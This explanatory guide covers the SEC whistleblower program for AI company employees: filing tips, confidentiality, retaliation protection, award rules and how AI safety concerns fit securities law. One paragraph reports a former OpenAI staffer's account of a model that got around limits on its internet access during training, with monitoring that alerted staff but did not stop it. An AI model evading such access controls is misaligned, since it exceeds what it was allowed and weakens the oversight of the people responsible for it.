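# The SEC whistleblower program and AI company disclosures

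## What the SEC program is and why AI employees turn to it

The SEC whistleblower program pays and protects people who report violations of US securities law, which covers the sale and trading of investments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces that law, runs the program, which Congress created in 2010. It mostly handles ordinary financial misconduct, such as market manipulation and fraudulent share offerings, but since 2024 employees of companies that develop advanced AI have also turned to it. That year, staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complained to the SEC about contracts that they argued kept them from talking to the authorities.

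### What the SEC regulates

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to restore confidence in markets that the federal government had largely left alone, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission*. The 1934 law also created the SEC. Both laws are based on disclosure. Public companies must publish meaningful financial and other information so that investors can, in the SEC's words, "judge for themselves" whether to buy.

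A security is an investment that someone buys in the hope of a return, such as a share in a company, a bond or a stake in a partnership. An issuer is a company that sells securities or proposes to, whether or not its shares trade on a stock exchange. A start-up that raises money by selling shares to a few venture capital funds is therefore an issuer. An enforcement action is a case that the SEC brings, in court or in its own administrative proceedings, against a person or company it accuses of breaking securities law. It can end in a fine, an order to give up illegal gains or a ban on further violations. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

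One case concerned GenesisAI, a start-up that was supposed to be building a marketplace for AI models. According to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the SEC alleged that the marketplace was never commercially viable and that the customer waitlist the company claimed to have did not exist. GenesisAI and its former chief executive settled. The reported allegations were about what the company told investors, not about harm its AI might cause.

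The agency also does not decide whether an investment is good. It cannot bar a sale of securities if the seller makes the proper disclosures, according to *Fundamental Mission* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016). The textbook's example is Petrogene Oil & Gas Associates, a tax shelter that sold $274 million of partnership interests in 1981 on a filing that warned of "a high degree of risk". Nor may the agency judge the merits of the investments that mutual funds choose, according to an SEC guide to the securities laws.

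The SEC does not judge whether a product is safe. If an AI developer gave investors an accurate and complete warning that its next model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, it could probably release the model without breaking securities law. But it could be in serious trouble over the same model if it assured investors that its safeguards worked when its own tests showed that they did not. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove, in *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), makes the same distinction for financial risk. Companies may take enormous risks, and investors may make bad investments, but companies may not mislead investors about what they are buying.

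David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, said in an October interview that the agency did not want to stand in the way of innovation. It wanted accurate disclosure of important information "so that investors know what they're getting into", as Reuters reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. The concerns behind the interview were financial: a possible AI bubble, and deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Woodcock also spoke of giving investors the full picture on potential risks, which could include safety risks, but nothing in the interview suggests that the SEC is looking for those.

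The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) lists examples of conduct the agency wants reported, including Ponzi schemes, insider trading, bribery of foreign officials, theft of funds, and false or misleading statements about a company. A report about AI safety will nearly always have to fit under the last of these. SEC staff add that the agency cannot act on information outside the securities laws, though it may refer a matter to another regulator where one exists.

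### Where the program came from and what it offers

Congress created the program in 2010, in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, as part of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act (Dodd-Frank), which rewrote much of American financial regulation. Section 922 of the act added section 21F, "Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protection", to the Securities Exchange Act. Frauds are hard to see from outside a company, so Congress wanted the people who could see them to bring the SEC specific, timely and credible information.

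By September 2023 the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 whistleblowers, including $279 million in a single award that year. In fiscal year 2026 it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, as Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The money comes from a fund financed by the sanctions that securities law violators pay, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

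The SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* (2024), the first page people see when filing a tip online, lists awards, protection from retaliation and enhanced confidentiality. Each has its own conditions, though people tend to talk about "SEC whistleblower protection" as one thing.

Money is the hardest of the program's benefits to get. The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or another authority asks them about the subject. The tip must contain original information, which comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and which the SEC did not already have from another source. It must reach the SEC on Form TCR (short for tip, complaint or referral) or through the online version. It must also lead to a covered action, which is a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million. If the tip meets all these conditions, the award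 is between 10 and 30% of the money collected. The GenesisAI settlement, in which the former chief executive agreed to pay $100,000 plus interest, was far too small for an award.

Confidentiality is much easier to qualify for than an award, and a whistleblower can have it without wanting an award. The SEC will, for instance, withhold a whistleblower's identity from anyone who requests its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections* explains that people who want only confidentiality should still answer "yes" when the form asks about joining the program. If a case goes to court or to an administrative hearing, however, the SEC may have to produce documents that reveal the whistleblower's identity. Whistleblowers can also stay anonymous to the SEC itself, but they must file through a lawyer to remain eligible for an award.

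Under Dodd-Frank, an employer may not fire, demote, suspend or harass an employee for reporting to the SEC what the employee reasonably believed was a violation of securities law. An employee who suffers such retaliation can sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay, even if the SEC loses its case or never opens one. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) stresses that the employee must have reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happened.

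So a person can have one of these benefits without another. Suppose a safety engineer tells her manager that she thinks the company is deceiving its investors, loses her job, and only then files a tip. She may still earn an award, but she has no claim under Dodd-Frank for the dismissal because her written report came too late. An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, covers some people who report only inside the company. If she had filed first and been reasonably mistaken about the facts, she would get no award but would have a good claim if the company fired her for filing. An outside analyst who works out a fraud from public documents can earn an award and has no job at the company to protect. Someone employed abroad can also earn an award, though Dodd-Frank does not specify how far its protection against retaliation extends outside the United States.

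SEC Rule 21F-17 also matters a good deal to AI employees. It forbids anyone, not only employers, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an employee with an illegal contract can report the contract but cannot sue under the rule.

### Why AI employees came to an investor-protection agency

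Much of what matters about the safety of an AI model is visible only to the people who build and test it. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) center their case for whistleblowing in the industry on this point in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They argue that understanding a system's risks often requires knowing the system intimately, and that government agencies have few people with the technical training to find out for themselves. Their paper advocates for a federal whistleblower bill, but their point about inside knowledge is hard to dispute.

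David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, had led transparency work on its safety team and followed the preparation of safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, summarized in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*), he described a model that got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning this unless OpenAI or someone who worked there disclosed it.

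Whether the law protects a person who reports such a thing depends mostly on whether the company broke a law. LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has instead written protections for particular industries, including rail, aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining, but not AI. State law fills some of the gaps. California's matters most because most frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable general-purpose models) are headquartered there. Its general whistleblower statute is strong, but it covers only reports that someone has violated a law or regulation. Courts in 44 states also recognize an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that offend public policy, but Wilson and colleagues note that courts have required the employee to point to a specific statutory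 violation there too. A few states go further, such as Illinois, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

LawAI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a user could, with a little effort, coax a model into giving very effective help with a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. If the release broke no law, the California statute would not protect that employee. California has since narrowed this gap for frontier AI companies with a new law, SB 53, but it came too late for the OpenAI staff who went to the SEC in 2024. That year, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks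 we are concerned about are not ...".

Having to point to a broken law affects how people describe their concerns. Devin Kim, an engineer who sued Elon Musk's company xAI in June 2026 over his dismissal, says he was fired for raising the risks AI poses to humanity. But in his lawsuit he argues that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*.

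AI employees also have no federal AI regulator to take their safety concerns to. An airline mechanic, by comparison, can go to the Federal Aviation Administration, which has investigators and can impose sanctions. The bills before Congress in December 2026 that would create an AI regulator are not law, and the code of conduct that AI companies accepted at the White House that September is voluntary. Some states have started to take an interest. New York's attorney general, for example, now invites confidential complaints from AI workers, as Mondaq reports in *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

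The SEC, by contrast, already had a working system for receiving tips and staff to read them. It accepted anonymous reports and could pay whistleblowers, which matters to people risking highly paid careers. It also had authority over the contracts that worried AI employees most. Wilson and colleagues quote one employee who, in an anonymous survey, knew of no government channel and assumed that using one would breach the confidentiality agreements they had signed. A few survey quotations cannot show how common that belief is. For reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, however, Rule 21F-17 bars companies from enforcing such agreements against employees. The rule does not protect reports to journalists or reports about dangers unrelated to securities.

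Securities law is an awkward fit for AI safety. Wilson and colleagues describe the legal theory that connects the two, under which a company misleads its investors if it makes public safety commitments that would matter to an investor and knowingly fails to keep them. They also point out that if a company made no commitments and built something very dangerous, its employees would have nothing to report under this theory. A careful company that publishes detailed promises is in this respect more exposed than a reckless one that keeps quiet, although silence can also mislead investors if it makes the company's other statements untrue.

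An employee with evidence that a model is dangerous also has to look at what the company told investors about the model and what it left out, because that determines whether the SEC can act.

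## How a tip is filed and what the SEC does with it

Whistleblowers have to explain to the SEC why a matter concerns investors. Question 8 of the SEC's *Form TCR* asks them to give all the relevant facts and explain why they believe those facts amount to a violation of federal securities law. SEC staff then decide whether investigators should see the tip, and the whistleblower may hear nothing more for years.

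### Filling in the form

The SEC gets around 35,000 tips, complaints and referrals a year through its website and only about 170 on paper, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025). The agency estimates that the online form takes 30 minutes to complete and the paper form 90 minutes. A careful tip about how an AI company tests its models would probably take much longer.

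The online system requires very little information. According to the SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020), people must name at least one person, company or website, describe the alleged wrongdoing and say whether they are filing as whistleblowers. Some must also give their lawyer's details.

On the paper form, the SEC also asks what kind of company the complaint concerns, and "private/closely held company" is one of the choices. It then asks what kind of misconduct took place. The misconduct categories are financial, and none covers unsafe products. Most complaints about an AI company's safety claims would go under "Corporate disclosure/reporting/other issuer matter", which includes false statements in offering documents and press releases.

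Other questions cover whether the whistleblower has already talked to SEC staff or another agency, whether they worked for the company and, if so, whether and when they reported the problem internally. They must also explain how they got their information and identify anything that came from a lawyer or from a conversation with a lawyer present. This could matter to an engineer who learned something at a meeting that the company's lawyers attended, because information covered by attorney-client privilege generally cannot earn an award. Further questions cover other obstacles to an award, such as having a close relative who works at the SEC.

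To be eligible for an award, a whistleblower must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. An honest mistake does not violate the declaration, but someone who knowingly lies can be prosecuted and lose any award. Online filers who want only the program's extra confidentiality must also complete the declaration, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024).

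Online filers immediately receive a submission number, which they can cite if they send more information later. People who mail or fax the form get no acknowledgement, so they should keep proof that they sent it. They should also check the mailing address, because the form's instructions list the SEC's headquarters in Washington, but the agency's website now directs mail to an office in Chantilly, Virginia. During a government shutdown, the SEC told people to send urgent tips through the website only.

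### The 30-day deadline

Some people contact the SEC before they have heard of Form TCR. For instance, an engineer might email a memo to an SEC lawyer she met at a conference. SEC Rule 21F-9 (*Procedures for submitting original information*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gives her 30 days from the email to submit the information on the form or through the SEC's website, with the signed declaration. If she misses the deadline, the SEC can still use the information, but she cannot get an award for it, even if she later resubmits it properly.

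The SEC must excuse a late filing if the whistleblower did not know about the requirement and files properly within 30 days of learning of it, or of the point at which the law assumes that they knew. Hiring a lawyer for the matter also starts the 30 days, if the whistleblower had not learned of the requirement earlier. For example, if the engineer sent her email on March 1 and first learned of the requirement when she hired a lawyer on June 1, her original deadline was March 31, but she could still meet this condition by filing by July 1. The SEC must also be able to show, from a record it can readily put together, that she unambiguously qualifies for an award in every other way. This is a demanding test, so it would be unwise to delay filing in the hope of meeting it.

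Telling a journalist or another government agency does not satisfy the rule. The whistleblower still has to send the information to the SEC.

### Filing anonymously

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but anonymous tipsters can receive an award only if they file through a lawyer.

The whistleblower fills in a paper Form TCR, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer. The lawyer checks the whistleblower's passport, driver's license or other government identification, reviews the form and keeps the signed original. The lawyer then files the tip without the whistleblower's name and certifies to the SEC that these steps are complete.

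The SEC can ask for the signed form if it is concerned that the whistleblower lied. The lawyer must then hand it over within seven days. The whistleblower has to consent to this in advance and cannot withdraw that consent. Whistleblowers must identify themselves to the SEC when they apply for an award, so anonymous filing protects them mainly during the investigation, when they may still be working at the company. Almost a quarter of award recipients had reported anonymously, according to figures from the SEC's 2016 annual report that the National Law Review cites.

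### From intake to investigation

Tips go first to the Office of Market Intelligence, part of the SEC's Enforcement Division. Its staff research each tip, record what they find and either close it or assign it to someone else. The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) tells them to look for tips that appear "credible, probative, and substantive", which they usually pass on to a regional office, a specialized unit or staff at headquarters. The SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit would be an obvious place to send a tip about an AI company. If the SEC is already investigating the company, a good tip generally goes to the staff on that case.

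Staff who think a tip is promising can open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary look at whether an investigation is worthwhile. They do not need much evidence to open one, since its purpose is to gather more. They should normally close the inquiry or turn it into an investigation within 60 days.

A full investigation requires a stronger case. Staff ask whether the facts suggest fraud or other serious misconduct, and then whether the case matters enough to justify the work. They consider how many investors the misconduct may have harmed, how much money they may have lost and whether it is continuing. They also favor cases on subjects the SEC has made a priority or involving practices that may be common across an industry. Danger to the public is not a listed factor, although it could make a false statement about a model more important to investors.

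At first, investigators mostly have to ask an AI company for documents and interviews. To compel cooperation with subpoenas and testimony under oath, they need a formal order of investigation. Until March 2025, the enforcement director could approve these orders. Now the SEC's commissioners, whom the president appoints, must approve them, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The change gives the commissioners more control over which cases go forward and may slow investigations of companies that refuse to cooperate.

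Some whistleblowers work closely with investigators. The SEC says that in one case that led to an award in fiscal 2025, a whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas. An engineer could similarly explain test results that securities lawyers would struggle to interpret.

If the staff plan to recommend charges, they usually send the company or person a "Wells notice" listing the proposed charges. The recipient typically has four weeks to argue against them. The commissioners then vote on whether to bring a case. They may approve a settlement that staff have negotiated, or authorize a lawsuit in federal court or a proceeding within the agency.

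An investigation can also end without a case because the evidence is weak, the conduct is old or the SEC has too few staff to pursue it. Since February 2026, the manual has also told staff to consider whether private lawsuits or another regulator could handle the matter better. Davis Polk expects defense lawyers to use this change to argue that a pending private lawsuit makes an SEC investigation unnecessary. If shareholders had already sued an AI company over its safety claims, the company's lawyers could make that argument.

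### How long the SEC has to sue

The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil fine or recover illegal profits. It has ten years to recover profits if the violation requires proof of scienter, roughly, that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless about the truth. It also has ten years to seek an injunction, a cease-and-desist order, or a ban on working in the securities industry. If a company misled investors in December 2026, for example, the SEC could seek a fine until December 2031 and an injunction until December 2036.

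Investigators who are running out of time can ask a company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period for an agreed time, but the company can refuse. A whistleblower who waits four years to report may therefore leave the SEC too little time to obtain a fine, because the investigation, Wells notice and vote must all happen in the fifth year.

### What the whistleblower hears

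The SEC generally will not comment on whether it has opened an investigation or how one is going. SEC staff admit that this can be frustrating but argue that secrecy protects investigations and the people involved in them. Investigators may or may not contact a whistleblower with questions.

When SEC staff decide not to recommend a case against a company, their general policy is to send it a termination letter, which does not clear the company of wrongdoing. Whistleblowers are not on the list of people who should receive one in the SEC's enforcement manual, so a company can know that an investigation is over while the person who prompted it is still waiting to hear.

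If a case succeeds and the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. Staff sometimes alert people who helped them, but whistleblowers are responsible for watching for the notice. The SEC can then take years to decide on an award. For example, it brought a case against DWS Investment Management Americas, an asset manager, in September 2023. SEC staff recommended denying Desiree Fixler an award in November 2024, and the SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) made the denial final.

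### How far confidentiality goes

The SEC treats every tip as confidential. For people who file as whistleblowers, federal law also limits the release of information that could reasonably reveal who they are. If staff show a company the evidence against it during the Wells process, they withhold material about whistleblowers. The SEC also usually removes names from award orders. In April 2026, it awarded more than $50 million for a tip about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, and it named neither the whistleblower nor the company, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reports.

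More than a few people may see a confidential tip. In 2020, most SEC offices and divisions had staff who could search the tip database, though the system could restrict access to sensitive notes and documents. The SEC may also share information with other federal, state and foreign authorities. Its enforcement staff are supposed to consult the Office of the Whistleblower, which runs the program, before sharing anything that could identify a whistleblower.

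A bigger risk for many AI employees is that the company will work out who they are. If investigators act on a tip by asking for a test report that only five people have seen, executives can guess where the tip came from. Filing anonymously would not prevent this. Question 11 on the form asks whistleblowers to identify any documents that could reveal their identity and explain why. An engineer might mention that a draft contains her comments or that only her team could open a certain folder.

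### Where tips get lost

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of them, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before.

Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, notes in *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) that the number of tips rose by 8% that year while the SEC's headcount fell by 17%. Excluding the two prolific filers, the number of tips rose by more than a third, from roughly 11,000 to 15,000. About 11% of all tips concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category that would probably include most complaints about an AI company's statements to investors.

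AI could greatly increase the number of tips. In October 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders warned that automation could increase it exponentially, even as it helped SEC staff process tips. The Berkman Klein Center's *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* quotes their warning. The fiscal 2025 figures do not show exponential growth, and the SEC's report on them gives no count of tips written with AI. But if two people can send 12,000 tips in a year, a few hundred people with AI agents could send millions. The SEC can bar people from receiving awards if they repeatedly make frivolous claims for them, and it barred five in fiscal 2025, but this would not stop them from submitting more tips.

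A good tip can also fail to reach the investigators who could use it. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (February 26, 2026), the SEC denied an award to someone who had sent it several tips about a company before it investigated that company and won sanctions of more than $1 million. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers* attributes the denial to officials' failure to read the tip. The SEC found only that the investigators had not received or reviewed the tips, because other staff had closed them all with the label "No Further Action" and had not forwarded them. The order does not establish whether those staff read the tips and thought little of them or barely looked at them.

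The investigators had started from news reports and the company's public filings, more than two years after most of the tips arrived. The whistleblower argued that this was not credible because the case dealt with the same issues as the tips. Whistleblower Network News treats that argument as fact, but the SEC rejected it. The SEC found that the tips made different allegations and that all but one arrived before the period the case covered. It blacked out most of the details, so outsiders cannot judge how much the tips and the case overlapped.

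Even on the SEC's account, the system did not work well. One tip arrived after investigators had begun looking into the company, but intake staff closed it too, without sending it to them. The whistleblower argued that the investigators should have searched the tip database themselves. Under the current manual, staff should do so before major decisions, such as opening an investigation, but the manual is only guidance and gives whistleblowers no rights. The SEC held that an award depends on the effect a tip actually had, not on what staff could have done with it. A whistleblower can therefore warn the SEC about a company years before it acts and still get no award if intake staff close the tip.

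### What an AI engineer should put in a tip

Since intake staff may be the only people who read a tip, it has to make sense to someone who knows securities law but not AI. SEC staff say they are more likely to forward a tip that is specific, credible and timely, such as one that names the people involved or points to internal documents.

Suppose a private AI company raised money in September 2026. In a presentation to investors, its chief executive promised that the company never released a model until outside experts had confirmed that the model could not help people make biological weapons. An engineer there knows that the company released its latest model in August, before the experts had finished, and that their draft report described serious problems.

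Her tip would be more useful if it started with the promise. She should quote the chief executive's exact words and give the date of the presentation, the names of any investors she knows were there, and where the SEC can find a copy. If she wrote only that the company is reckless and that its model might kill thousands of people, she might be right, but the SEC would have little to investigate.

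She should then identify the records that contradict the promise, including the draft report, with its title, date and authors, and any message showing that the chief executive had read it. If the chief executive saw the report in August, the September promise looks like a lie. If the report arrived in October, the chief executive may have believed the promise, although the early release would still need explaining.

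The engineer also needs to explain why investors would have cared. Perhaps the presentation cited the safety tests as a reason hospitals would buy the model, or a large customer could cancel its contract if the company skipped them. Without such a link, SEC staff may treat the tip as a safety dispute that belongs with another agency.

She does not need to have every document. On the form, she can identify materials she does not possess and say where they are, so she can describe a file without copying it. Whether she may take copies is a separate legal question. She should distinguish what she saw herself from what colleagues told her and what she only suspects, because she is signing under penalty of perjury and investigators will need to know whom to question. She should also explain the tests in plain language, because a securities lawyer may not know what a score of 62% on a virology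 test means or why it counted as too dangerous for release under the company's own policy.

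## Who can be paid, how much, and how often

A whistleblower can send the SEC an accurate tip about a case it goes on to win and still receive nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, according to its annual report. Its grounds for denial include that the person filed only after investigators had contacted them and that investigators never used the tip.

### The conditions for an award

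A tip doesn't count as voluntary if the SEC, Congress, another federal agency or a state attorney general has already asked the whistleblower about the subject in an investigation. The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the government's online text of SEC Rule 21F-4, includes questions put to the whistleblower's lawyer and questions the whistleblower was free not to answer. If a Senate committee investigating an AI company wrote to its former employees with questions, those who had not yet reported what they knew would probably lose their chance of an award. Questions from an employer don't have this effect, so an engineer can still file voluntarily after her company has interviewed her.

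An analysis of public documents counts as original information only if it reveals something that is not generally known. Repeating an allegation from a lawsuit or a news article does not count unless the whistleblower was a source for it. A whistleblower can still earn an award for information that materially adds to what the SEC already knows about a matter.

The information must also have helped the case. Usually this means it led staff to open an investigation or to look at different conduct in an existing one. If the authorities were already investigating the same conduct, the whistleblower generally must have contributed significantly to the case's success, which is harder.

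Penalties, repaid profits and interest count toward the $1 million threshold for sanctions, and the SEC combines the sanctions from proceedings that arise from the same facts. If an AI company paid $700,000 over a false claim to investors and its chief executive paid $400,000 in a separate proceeding, the $1.1 million total would be enough. A case that ended only in an order to stop misleading investors would not qualify the whistleblower for an award. Cases about contracts that silence employees can also end in penalties too small for an award.

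### Telling the company or the press first

Many employees would rather report a problem internally before going to the government. When the SEC (2010) proposed the program's rules, it worried that the prospect of an award would weaken companies' own systems for dealing with violations. Now, if someone reports internally and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as received on the date of the internal report.

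For example, an engineer might tell her company's compliance office on March 1 that the company is deceiving investors about a failed safety test. If she files with the SEC within 120 days, by June 29, the agency will treat her information as if it had arrived on March 1, which puts her ahead of a colleague who filed in April. If the company itself passes her report to the SEC, she can get credit for what the company provided, but she must still file by the same deadline. The earlier date helps only with her claim to an award, not with protection against retaliation.

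The courts have enforced the deadline. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a woman had complained to her company but had not reported directly to the SEC. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the agency could refuse her an exemption, as Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026) explains. The ruling is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

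Going to a journalist first is riskier, because the 120-day rule does not cover the press. If SEC staff read the article and call the source before the source has filed, a later tip does not count as voluntary. The SEC denied an award to a man known in court as John Doe because he filed only after it had contacted him. Senior Circuit Judge Rogers (2026) wrote in the D.C. Circuit's opinion that Doe's disclosures to the media led to a successful SEC case against a large company, and that Doe repeatedly answered questions from Congress and SEC staff.

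He may still be paid. In what appears to be the same case, the court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its denial and told it to reconsider whether refusing the award was in the public interest (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*). That September, the same court upheld the SEC's denial of an award to another man, who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but approached the SEC only when its investigation was well under way (Law360, *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*).

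Schepis (2025), in a law review comment, asks whether technicalities like these are shutting out whistleblowers who would otherwise qualify. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* argues that Congress borrowed the idea of original information from two older programs, one for fraud against the government and one for tax fraud. People who go to the press first can still earn awards under both. The critics have a point, since the SEC used Doe's information and has so far paid him nothing. But an employee who wants to talk to a journalist can avoid the problem by filing with the SEC first, even if only by a few hours.

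### Claiming the money

Whistleblowers apply for an award on Form WB-APP. If they don't file it within 90 days of the SEC's notice of a covered action, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) bars the claim.

A whistleblower whose tip leads to a covered action can also receive a share of the money from a related action, a case that another authority brings based on the same information. A criminal prosecution by the Justice Department is a typical example. The law firm Pugsley Wood (2026) announced that a client would receive $3.5 million from an SEC case and a related prosecution. If the related case is still open when the whistleblower applies to the SEC, the whistleblower has 90 days from the final order in that case to claim a share of the money (eCFR).

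A state attorney general's case counts toward an award only if it is criminal, so a civil fine under California's SB 53 would not add to one. If another authority has its own award program, the SEC will pay for that authority's case only in some situations. Under the SEC's 2022 rules, these include cases where the other program could pay meaningfully less, or where the SEC's own award for the case could not exceed $5 million.

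### Jobs that limit a claim

Some people cannot use what they learn at work to earn an award, because their job is to help the company obey the law.

Lawyers generally cannot claim an award for information they got from representing a client. The main exception is information that legal ethics rules would let them disclose. Officers and directors cannot claim an award for allegations that someone else brought to them, or for information from the company's system for handling possible violations of law, but they can for what they see themselves. For example, a chief scientist who is a company officer can report a colleague she saw deleting failed test results and claim an award, but she is subject to the restriction if she learned of the deletion from an employee.

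Rule 21F-4 also restricts employees whose principal duties involve compliance or internal audit, and outside firms that do such work or investigate possible lawbreaking. Outside accountants face a similar restriction when they discover a client's violation during work that securities law requires. People generally cannot avoid these restrictions by giving the information to a friend who files instead.

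Except for lawyers and others who rely on privileged information, these people can become eligible in three ways. They can file immediately if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Danger to the public is not enough, so an employee who feared that a model could help someone start an epidemic would have to explain how this threatened the company's finances, perhaps through ruinous lawsuits. They can also file immediately if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, for instance by destroying test records.

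Otherwise they must wait 120 days after giving the information to their supervisor, the audit committee, or the company's chief legal or compliance officer. If it was clear when they received the information that one of these people already had it, the 120 days start on the day they received it.

### Is an AI safety evaluator a compliance employee?

Rule 21F-4 does not define "compliance", and no SEC order or court decision appears to have applied the term to AI safety staff.

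An evaluator who measures what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a virus, is probably not a compliance employee. She is testing a product, like a crash-test engineer at a carmaker. In 2010, the SEC wanted to protect the processes companies use to handle possible violations of securities law, and a virology test is not part of those processes.

It is harder to say whether the restriction on compliance employees covers someone whose job is to find breaches of the company's safety framework, its published policy on testing models for severe risks. She reads the policy, checks what the engineers did and reports any breaches, much as a compliance officer at a bank would. The SEC could argue that she is covered because the restriction on officers mentions "possible violations of law" and the one on compliance employees does not. Its argument would be stronger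 where SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, because a breach of the framework could then also break the law.

The evaluator could answer that the rule groups compliance employees with auditors and people who investigate lawbreaking, which suggests that "compliance" means compliance with the law. If every company policy counted, the rule could also cover factory inspectors and people who check that laboratory staff wear goggles. The narrower reading seems better, but she would be unwise to risk a large award on it.

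Whether the rule applies depends on an employee's principal duties, so an engineer who audits the framework one day a month is less likely to be restricted than the head of framework compliance. The rule also restricts only information that an employee obtained because of her role. If the head of compliance heard the chief executive mislead investors at a party, she could probably report the remark like anyone else, but the test results that proved it false would probably still be restricted.

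Outside testers have a similar problem. A firm that measures a model's hacking ability does technical work, but one that certifies that a developer followed its framework looks more like a firm hired to perform compliance functions.

Even if the SEC decided that an evaluator was a compliance employee, she might only have to wait 120 days to become eligible for an award. Her supervisor will often see a test result when she does, which could start the 120 days. But the supervisor may not know that the result contradicts what the company told investors, so the evaluator should point this out in writing.

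An evaluator who waits could lose the benefit of an earlier internal report. She must file with the SEC within 120 days to keep that report's date, but she must let at least 120 days pass to use the waiting-period exception, so the two rules overlap on a single day at best. If she is unsure of her status, she should talk to a lawyer well before day 120.

### How the SEC sets the amount

The whistleblowers in a case share a total of 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-5 Amount of award*. Two people might therefore receive 20% and 10%, but not 30% each.

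The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* lists the factors that can change the award percentage. It goes up for important information, extensive help to investigators and reporting through the company's internal channels. The SEC can also consider the dangers that the violation posed to "investors or others". If an AI company's false assurances about its safeguards had kept a dangerous model in use, a whistleblower could argue for a larger award because the lie threatened far more people than the shareholders.

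The SEC lowers the award percentage if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, waited too long to report it or interfered with internal reporting. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had participated in or profited from the misconduct, and none for interference. Employees of AI companies often own shares in their company, and one who sold shares at a price inflated by false safety claims might get a smaller award for having profited.

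If 30% of the money collected is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that it should award the full 30%. This presumption applies only if the whistleblower did not join in the wrongdoing or undermine internal reporting, and generally only if they did not unreasonably delay reporting. The SEC can still award less if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would be against the public interest.

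If the SEC fines an AI company for lying to investors about its safety tests and collects $12 million, the presumptive award is 30%, or $3.6 million, because that is under the limit. If the SEC collects $30 million instead, 30% is $9 million, which is over the limit, so the presumption does not apply. The award could be anywhere from $3 million to $9 million.

The cutoff comes at about $16.7 million collected, and above it a larger collection can lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower would presumptively receive $4.8 million if the SEC collected $16 million, but could receive as little as $2 million if it collected $20 million. The SEC may not reduce an award because the dollar amount seems too high, though it may increase one that seems too low.

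All these figures depend on the money collected, which can be much less than the amount a court orders. If a court ordered a start-up to pay $30 million and it went bankrupt after paying $12 million, the whistleblower's presumptive award would be $3.6 million, provided the SEC did not expect to collect much more. When the SEC made an award in fiscal 2025 to the whistleblower who had helped its staff prepare subpoenas, it had not yet collected any money, so the whistleblower had received nothing.

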